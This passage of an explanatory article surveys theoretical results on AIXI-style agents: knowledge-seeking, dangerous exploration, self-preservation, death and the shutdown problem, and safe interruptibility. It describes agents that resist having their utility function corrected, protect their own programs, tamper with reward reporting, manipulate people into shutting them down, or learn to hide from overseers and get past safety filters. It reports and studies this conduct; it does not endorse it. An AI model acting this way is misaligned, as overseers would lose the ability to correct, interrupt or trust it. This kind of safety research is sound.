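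Ring and Orseau make a narrower claim, about an optimal, non-learning agent. This agent knows the true environment when it predicts the results of its actions, but still scores its history with ρ, as if it did not know. They say that it "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves room for occasional use, as in the screen example. They write only that they expect an agent that has to learn to behave similarly.

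The argument also holds only if the agent has unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power might know the program it gave the box but be unable to predict what it will print. It could have the box print the digits of a number that is slow to calculate, and count each digit as new knowledge.

### Noise that looks like knowledge

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In environments with real randomness, each candidate environment gives probabilities instead of definite predictions, and ρ(*h*) becomes the probability that the whole mixture gave to the history. A long series of coin flips has a tiny probability under every candidate, so the agent's utility rises with each flip even though the agent has learned nothing about which environment it is in. Orseau said such an agent might watch a detuned television forever, and that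 one could fairly call this self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected the defect by changing the utility to expected information gain. This measures how much the agent's uncertainty about its environment shrinks. The uncertainty is the entropy of the weights *w* that the agent gives to the candidate environments ν, measured in bits:

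$$\mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$$

The information gain is this entropy before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. For a single observation, its expected value also equals

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

where Ent(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture's prediction and Ent(ν) is the entropy of the prediction that environment ν makes. An agent that maximises the first term alone is what Leike calls entropy-seeking, and it is a close relative of Ring and Orseau's agent. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew exactly which environment it was in. In deterministic environments this term is zero, so the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents want the same things.

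An agent with a television and a gauge illustrates the difference. The agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in environment A or environment B. In both, the television shows one of four patterns, each with a 25% chance. The gauge reads "high" 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B.

| Observation | Entropy of the prediction (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
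| Television, any look | 2 | 0 |
| Gauge, first look | 1 | 0.53 |
| Gauge, second look | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Before the first look at the gauge, the weights are 1/2 and 1/2, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Whatever the gauge reads, the weights become 9/10 and 1/10, or 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The entropy-seeking agent watches the television every time, and after ten looks it has collected 20 bits of surprise without gaining any knowledge. Ring and Orseau's utility also ranks the television higher, because it is −1/4 after one look at the television and −1/2 after one look at the gauge. The information-seeking agent reads the gauge because it plans by the average gain, which is positive even though a second reading that contradicts the first would return the weights to 1/2 and 1/2.

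The AIXIjs demonstration includes a grid with one tile that produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents get stuck watching it, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the rest of the grid.

Entropy-seeking can fail even without visible noise if the prior is a semimeasure, as Solomonoff's is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two environments and two actions. The first action has a 10% chance of producing an output, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The second action has a 50% chance of producing a 0 in both environments. Only the first action can tell the environments apart, but it scores 0.43 while the second scores 0.5, because the agent wrongly counts the chance that the output will stop as something to learn. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes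 the error.

The choice of utility still matters for current work on exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Entropy-seeking agents always keep the display, however much weight they give to the future. Information gain is more reliable, but some ways of adding it up over time also favour inferior exploration. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted total information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration when the number of possible worlds is finite.

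### What the agent eventually learns

Leike and Hutter report that in deterministic computable environments, both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent come to do as well as possible by their own measure. Unlike AIXI, the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Orseau and colleagues prove this for any computable environment, random or not.

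In the two-button example, pressing the left button teaches the agent nothing, because the reward is the same in every candidate environment. The first press of the right button is expected to provide about 0.70 bits of information, so the knowledge-seeker presses it immediately, even if it looks only one press ahead. More generally, an action is worth trying if the agent is still very uncertain about it.

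The theorem requires realizability, but it holds for any countable set of candidates and any prior over them, including the universal prior.

### Why an honest learner can still be dangerous

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence, since it was the only agent in their analysis that behaved as intended. But the intended behavior was only to learn about the real world, and the agent's utility function has no term for human welfare. If the agent is unsure how a city would respond to losing its water supply, cutting off the water is an experiment that can be expected to increase its knowledge. The agent values the people in the city only as sources of further observations. It also receives no reward, so people can't use reward to tell it to stop.

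Orseau and colleagues show that the agent avoids inescapable traps, because an agent that sees the same thing forever learns nothing more. This caution protects the agent's own future learning, so it lasts only while there is enough left to learn. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a door leads to a trap, and going through would settle the question. Going through is then worth at least 0.08 bits of information. While the agent can learn more than that elsewhere, it has a reason to stay out. Once it has learned nearly everything else within its horizon, going through becomes the better choice.

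Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can come from curiosity as well as from the pursuit of reward. Their argument is theoretical and concerns a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions. They reinterpret one term in its objective as empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If two regions offer equal reward, this agent prefers the one where it has more control.

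But empowerment and knowledge are different quantities. In the alarm example, Viteri and colleagues show that an agent maximising empowerment keeps the display, which responds to its buttons, and gives up the inspection. Hayashi and Takahashi's result therefore does not carry over directly to Orseau's agent, but a simpler argument does apply: instruments, energy and freedom from interference all help an agent run more experiments.

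### The price of trying everything

Researchers have also used knowledge-seeking to fix AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp maximises reward most of the time, but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the amount it could gain exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced a similar agent, Inq, which becomes more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

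Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for common ways of discounting future reward. This means that in every computable environment ν, with probability 1, the value of its policy π approaches the best achievable value:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

Both values are measured from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

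Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this guarantee puts the agent itself at risk. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action yields close to the maximum reward forever. Then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

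The proof first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Take any computable course of action that lasts a fixed number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows that course from that situation only *n* times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent follows the course for the (*n* + 1)th time, and then gives maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
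3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it sees and does exactly the same things in both environments.
4. In the second environment, it therefore passes up maximum reward again and again, while its actual prospects stay below the maximum. The gap in value does not close, which contradicts the guarantee.

So the agent follows every such course of action infinitely often. For courses longer than one step, the proof also uses induction. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 1% risk, that bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A weaker guarantee, which only requires the shortfall in value to vanish on average over time, leads to almost the same result.

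Incapacitation can also be a serious loss. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but a person or an autopilot unable to do so would have lost most of their abilities. The theorem also covers any other event that the agent's history would reveal, such as the death of a bystander.

Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms designed under the common assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically where that assumption is false. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out and might be missing out on a lot.

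AIXI makes a similar choice when it stops exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent with a simplified version of AIXI's beliefs can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what continued exploration leads to. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent can fall into a trap before it stops exploring.

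The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and an agent might run for longer than anyone needs it before trying the fatal action. The theorem also depends on requiring success in every computable environment, including contrived ones that give reward only from the thousandth attempt onward. Designers can avoid this result by ruling out such environments, but they then need to know something about the real world in advance. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that no agent can guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments, and they leave exploration to trusted mentors.

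### The assumptions behind these results

Orseau's agent does not use reward, but it still plans explicitly to maximise a number. The theorem on exploration applies to any agent with the guarantee, even one that does no such planning. It uses reward only to judge how well the agent does.

The universal prior matters because it excludes no computable environment. The exploration theorem needs that breadth for its guarantee to cover every such environment, but the agent does not have to be Bayesian. A knowledge-seeking agent can use a narrower prior if it includes the true environment.

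Ring and Orseau expect the knowledge-seeking agent to avoid deceiving itself even when the environment can rewrite its program, but the agent then also has to protect that program to keep learning. The theorem on exploration assumes that agent and environment are separate, and it defines destruction only by its effect on the history, such as a reward of zero at every later step.

The assumption of unlimited computation matters most to the claim that an agent cannot surprise itself. The proof about exploration doesn't require any minimum computing power. But BayesExp and Inq, in their general form, weigh all computable environments, which no real computer can do. The theorem is therefore more useful as a limit on what designers can safely ask of a machine than as a prediction of what any particular machine will do.

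## Self-preservation, death and shutdown

AIXI's environment cannot affect its program, but people can switch off, damage or rewrite a real machine. Several researchers have extended the theory to ask whether an ideal agent would try to prevent this. The answer depends on details that seem minor, such as whether the rewards are positive or negative.

### The survival agent

After introducing the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. They defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argued that a reward-seeker with a delusion box can behave exactly like this survival agent.

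The argument rests on a special case with only two possible programs, the reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and makes the box report a reward of 0. Ring and Orseau also assume that the box can change the reward without hiding the rest of the world, so the reward-seeker can still see threats coming. The reward-seeker sets its reward to 1 while its own program runs, and the reward stays at 0 once the simpleton takes over. The total reward therefore equals the number of steps the original program survives, which is what the survival agent maximises.

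Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead. If it faces a 1% risk of replacement at each step, it can expect a total reward of about 63. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the expected total to about 95. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can raise the total only by surviving longer.

The argument covers only an agent that knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to expect the same of a learning agent, but they don't prove it. The argument also depends on the replacement program being a simpleton. The reward-seeker protects its own program only because it expects less reward without it, so it would lose nothing if the replacement also set the box to report 1.

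The other agents' goals are less closely tied to survival. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might look for a safe state before it uses the box, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". A knowledge-seeker also protects its program, but survival cannot become its only aim because an intact program does not by itself bring new knowledge.

### Which agents keep their goals

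An agent might also change itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will protect their goals, because a future self with different goals would do less for the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They compare three kinds of agent:

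- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified self would really do.

Their example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug also lets it send a command that resets its utility function to 1 in every situation. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the program wins 60% of its games. After the reset, its utility would no longer depend on winning, and it would win only 10%.

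| Agent | Value per game if it leaves itself alone | Value per game if it sends the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Sends it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

According to the theorem about realistic agents, an agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that are equally good by its original utility function. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties at random. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It doesn't rule out wireheading, because a realistic agent playing chess won't rewrite its utility function but may still tamper with the program that reports who won.

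According to Everitt and colleagues, agents designed on the assumption that their actions never affect them are typically ignorant of the possibility that they do. AIXI is designed this way, so it has no reason to protect its program and might wreck it by accident. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects itself because they rewrote the agent's definition to make its program part of the world.

A realistic agent judges any change to itself by its current utility function, which protects it from self-inflicted changes but also makes it hard to correct. Suppose the designers find that they gave the chess player the wrong utility function and want to replace it. The agent will resist, because the replacement looks as bad to it as the faulty command did: either would produce a future self that wins fewer games by the current function's standard. It may also remove its own exploration routine,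 since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's universal prior does contain something that could represent death. The prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history *h* and action *a*, environment ν gives death the probability

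$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If ν gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. This interpretation is natural because the agent needs a new percept before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. In AIXI's formula, a future adds nothing more to the total once it ends, and an endless run of zeros also adds nothing. This value for death follows from the way the formula adds up rewards, so nobody has to choose it.

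This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the scale of its rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because every option loses the same amount. Here, death keeps its value of 0 while everything else moves. Take an agent that can either work for ten more steps or jump off a cliff:

| How the designers write the rewards | Work for ten steps | Jump |
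|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, with 0.6 per step for work | 6 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 0, with −0.4 per step for work | −4 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 0, with an explicit death state that pays −1 per step | −4 | −10 |

When rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent works. Shifting the range to −1 to 0 makes death the best possible outcome, so the agent jumps instead. Adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts by the same amount as the others restores the original choice.

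The theorems concern an agent that knows the true environment and has an action that would certainly kill it at once. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0, the agent avoids the fatal action. If rewards are always negative, it takes the fatal action. If rewards can be either positive or negative, the agent prefers death whenever it expects its future rewards to add up to less than 0.

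### Why survival makes the agent overconfident

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and its evidence on this point is lopsided. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with a probability of 10% at every step. Its safe twin produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. If the agent starts out giving the two environments equal weight, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky one by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are

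$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

The agent now gives the risky environment a probability of about 11%, so it estimates its chance of dying at the next step to be about 1%, although the true chance is still 10%.

Bayes' rule works correctly here. If equal numbers of agents started in the risky and the safe environment, about 89% of those still running after 20 steps would be in the safe one. But an agent in the risky environment can never discover its mistake, because the only evidence for that environment would be its own death, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds the agent gives the risky environment never rise while it survives, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to 0 on the path it actually follows.

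The effect applies only to risks that the agent takes. An agent that always walks away from a cliff learns nothing about jumping, because its percepts would be the same whether jumping was fatal or harmless. It may go on believing that a jump would kill it. But an agent that works near a hazard every day and has been lucky so far will grow bolder.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could limit the danger from a very capable agent. The agent would work until it became competent enough to end its own existence, and would then do so instead of improving itself further. Most proposals of this type, called tripwires, require designers to specify a forbidden condition and detect when the agent meets it. An agent that wants to die has no reason to get around the tripwire, as a clever agent otherwise might.

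"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" calls the proposal tentative and warns that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, because designers would have to provide a way for it to die that harms nobody else. The theory raises two further problems. First, the maximum reward has to be below 0, because otherwise an agent that takes control of its reward channel can set the reward to 0 forever, which is worth exactly as much as dying. Second, if the agent tries to destroy itself and finds that it is still running, it will shift its beliefs towards environments in which that method never works, which gives it a reason to try something more drastic.

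*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes a philosophical case for a similar design that doesn't depend on AIXI. Goldstein and Robinson would give an AI shutdown as its only final goal and then put obstacles in its way. If designers worry that the AI may learn to hack, they can keep its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that can't break the lock has to earn access by doing useful tasks. If it learns to break the lock, it will use that skill to switch itself off, and the designers will know that it can hack.

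Shutdown is easier to define as a goal than human flourishing, and it limits what the AI does after it succeeds. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting and making spares. An AI that has shut down can't take any further precautions. But an AI trained to press a shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself and disconnect the button so that it can press it forever. Goldstein and Robinson therefore mention Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible way to build in the goal of shutdown more deeply.

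The main objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. If people switch it off when it misbehaves, it has a reason to misbehave. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers would learn from each failure, since the AI ends up switched off. In their example, an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead. The designers could respond by cutting its computing power to just above the point of shutdown, so that misbehaviour becomes a slow route to its goal. The reply works in this example, but it is much weaker if the quickest way to force a shutdown is to do serious damage, because people may not get a second attempt.

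Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge several other dangers. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against a permanent one. An AI that regards every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy the world to be sure that none is left running. Unlike Martin and colleagues' agent, their design also requires a suitable obstacle for each dangerous ability. But they don't have to assume that an agent will value its own end at exactly 0.

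### Missing probability as ignorance

That value of 0 depends on treating missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. No algorithm can identify and remove every program that stops printing, so the universal prior includes such programs. When one stops, it may just have no prediction for what comes next.

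On their alternative reading, missing probability means that the agent doesn't know what comes next. In the example with percepts at 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 could belong to either percept. The first percept's probability is then somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7, and the other's between 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that has to act on a whole set of probability distributions needs a rule for doing so. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious one, the Choquet integral, which gives each policy its lowest expected utility over all the distributions in the set:

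$$V^\pi=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu^\pi)}\mathbf{E}_p[u]$$

Core(ν^π) is the set of distributions that share out the missing probability in some way, and *u* is the agent's utility.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The rule then gives the same values as the death reading, so the standard AIXI behaves as before. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step. Jumping off the cliff is therefore worth −10 instead of 0, and the agent keeps working. Martin and colleagues' tripwire no longer functions, because the agent no longer prefers death.

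The two readings can also differ when every reward is positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2, but half the probability is lost each time the agent takes the risky action. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ.

| What the agent assumes about missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
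| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, ignoring programs that make no prediction | 1 | 2 |

The risky action is worse than the safe one if the missing probability represents death, but better if it represents ignorance, because even the worst continuation then gives a reward of 1, the lowest in this environment. The last row uses Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The agent then treats the action as having no risk, which would be a fatal mistake if the missing probability did represent death.

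Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which reading is right. They call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their framework also replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further they are in the future. A designer who keeps the death reading can then specify how good or bad each possible ending is. The cautious rule also has a technical advantage. Under certain conditions, a computer can approximate the rule's values from below, which is not true in general of the death reading with negative rewards.

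### Safe interruptibility

Setting the value of shutdown correctly is hard even when designers can choose it freely. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose the agent's remaining work is worth 6 and shutdown is worth 0. The chance that someone presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, but the agent can interfere to make it 10% or 90%. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 3 and lowering the chance to 10% has an expected value of 5.4, so the agent would give up as much as 2.4 in value to lower it. If the remaining work is worth −4, the agent does best by raising the chance to 90%. It is indifferent only if the work is worth exactly 0, the same as shutdown.

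Thornley proves more general theorems that don't assume the agent maximises expected utility. They suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and that more patient agents will give up more to get the outcome they prefer.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) explores how people could interrupt a learning agent repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn from these interruptions to expect less reward for working outside, although the designers still want it to go out.

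Their solution makes an interruption part of the agent instead of part of the task. When the operator presses the button, the agent's observations stay as they are, but another policy temporarily chooses its actions. With π for the agent's own policy, π^INT for the interruption policy, *I* for whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θₜ for the chance that the interruption takes effect, the combined policy is

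$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)=\theta_t I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi$$

The chance θₜ starts below 1 because an agent that people stopped every time it went outside would never learn what is out there. It has to rise towards 1 over time. The policy π is safely interruptible if, along the histories that the interrupted agent actually experiences,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

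where both values assume that no further interruptions will occur. In other words, the agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. A weaker version requires the gap to vanish only on average over time.

One term in an agent's learning rule can determine whether the agent meets this definition. Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two places, here called the hall and the yard. Staying in the hall gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and walking back and forth between the hall and the yard gives 1 per step. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, walking is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Suppose that on at least half of the visits to the yard, an interruption forces the agent to take an action that gives no reward. Walking is then worth at most 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will stay in the hall, where nobody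 interrupts it.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table *Q* of estimated values for each action in each state. After a step with reward *r* that leads to state *s*′, they move the old estimate towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and *a*ₜ₊₁ is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose both algorithms have learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the yard, walking back is then worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1. The agent walks into the yard for a reward of 1 and is then interrupted. Q-learning uses the best available action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. After enough interruptions, Sarsa learns to stay in the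 hall.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments where every state remains reachable, provided it explores enough. Sarsa is not, but a small change to its update fixes this by using the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the question to several agents that learn alongside one another.

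Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on whether its learning target includes the effect of the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, instead explains the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by noting that Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict behaviour reliably, since the corrected Sarsa still learns about its own policy yet ignores interruptions. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, do include the override's effect. They can learn to hide from an overseer, or to choose actions that get past a safety filter.

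Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm that ignores an operator's changes to its actions will also ignore changes caused by a broken arm, so it won't learn to avoid breaking the arm. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent has the same weakness. Engineers may want an agent that doesn't take the off switch into account but is careful with its own hardware, and these algorithms do not distinguish between operator overrides and hardware damage.

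Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to show that very capable agents need not resist interruption. They couldn't use AIXI for the proof because it can stop exploring too soon, so they used an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter. This agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a list that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. With minor changes, it satisfies the weaker definition of safe interruptibility in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it in full.

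Their proof allows interruptions to take effect with probability

$$\theta_t=1-\frac{1}{\log(t+1)}$$

The probability that the button works rises very slowly, from about 86% after 1,000 steps to 93% after a million, and reaches 99% only after about 10⁴³ steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule would also work. The agent also has to keep exploring forever, which can be fatal in an environment with traps unless the interruptions come in time.

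Orseau and Armstrong's result assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward, so it doesn't help with a badly specified goal. It describes the agent's behaviour in the long run and implies little about its early decisions. It also concerns interruptions after which the agent resumes, whereas a permanent shutdown leaves no later behaviour for the theorem to describe. An agent that expects no more interruptions has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working. It also won't prepare for a stop it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot switched off every night at 2 a.m. should finish or secure its work beforehand, and that this may require a completely different solution.

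### Where AIXI's assumptions enter

The survival and death results depend on the agent explicitly maximising reward. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents also covers other utility functions, but it still assumes that the agent plans to maximise one. Safe interruptibility depends more on how the agent learns from reward than on the reward itself, since Q-learning and Sarsa can receive identical rewards yet treat interruptions differently.

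The universal prior matters most for Martin and colleagues' definition of death, because the prior includes programs that stop. If an agent's probabilities always sum to one, its designers have to add death to its model themselves and assign it a value. Any Bayesian agent that considers both a risky environment and an otherwise identical safe one will become overconfident as it survives, even without a universal prior.

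Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI treats its own policy as fixed and assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Martin and colleagues keep this assumption and treat death as nothing more than the end of the agent's input. Everitt and colleagues let the agent change itself but do not let anyone else change it. Ring and Orseau relax the assumption the most by storing the agent's program inside the environment, although an infinitely fast machine outside still runs it.

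Both that machine and the realistic agent's ability to foresee the effects of every change to itself require unlimited computation. The results about Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa need neither, so engineers can apply them to ordinary programs, as long as the environment is finite and the agent can recover from its mistakes.

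## How AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior

Each reference machine gives a different universal prior. The choice of machine matters little to a predictor in the long run, but it can determine everything an agent does. Under some universal priors, AIXI sticks to a useless policy forever if that policy keeps earning a little reward.

### Why a predictor recovers from a bad choice

Changing the reference machine can increase program lengths by a constant, the length of a compiler that translates between the two machines. A 1,000-bit compiler adds about 347 to Solomonoff's bound on the forecaster's total squared error over an infinite sequence. For sequences that involve no chance, Leike gives a simpler bound of *K*(*x*) on the number of wrong predictions.

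The choice of programming language still matters in the short run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows this with a string of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language where "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, a forecaster using that language might be almost certain that the next digit will be a 1. If a 0 appears instead, the forecaster has made one error and drops the hypothesis for good.

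This correction works because the next digit appears whatever the forecaster predicted. But if a wrong prior makes an agent avoid an action, as in the two-button example, the agent never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this lack of evidence to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly. They conclude that AIXI cannot have a guarantee like the predictor's.

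### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent lives for exactly *m* steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary machine *U*, Leike and Hutter build a new machine *U*′ that treats the first *m* bits of any program as a key *s*. Wherever the key has a 1, *U*′ swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to *U*:

$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:m})=U(p,\;a_{1:m}\oplus s)$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for this swapping. *U*′ is still universal, because an all-zero key leaves every action unchanged. But a random program has a random key, and all keys have equal weight.

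With a lifetime of three steps there are eight keys. If the agent presses left three times, the keys turn this into each of the eight possible sequences of presses, once each, and the same is true of any other three presses. The programs therefore receive the same mixture of actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

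A reader could easily dismiss this example as a trick, because every program for *U*′ has to be longer than *m* bits and a longer lifetime requires a different machine. A predictor whose shortest program is longer than *m* bits has no guarantee for its first *m* predictions either. The next construction is harder to dismiss because it needs only a few bits and works for an agent with no fixed lifespan.

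### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that someone else has chosen. They build it as follows:

1. Choose any policy π that a computer could carry out, such as "always press left", and a small number ε. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that punishes deviation. As long as all the agent's actions have matched π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does. From the first deviation onwards, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
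3. Mix the two, with far more weight on the punishing environment:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture is universal because every computable environment keeps some weight, ε/2 times what it had before. The weights sum to less than one, which the theory allows.

While the agent follows π, it can't find evidence against ν. Both parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. After any history *h* that follows π, the weights are

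$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad w(\xi\mid h)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.01, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 99.01% at the start, and still does after a million steps.

It remains to compare the values of obeying and deviating. Leike and Hutter scale both rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1. The two parts of the mixture agree about what π will earn, so obeying is worth at least the value that ξ alone gives to π. Deviating is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise:

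$$V(\text{deviate})\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx 0.0099$$

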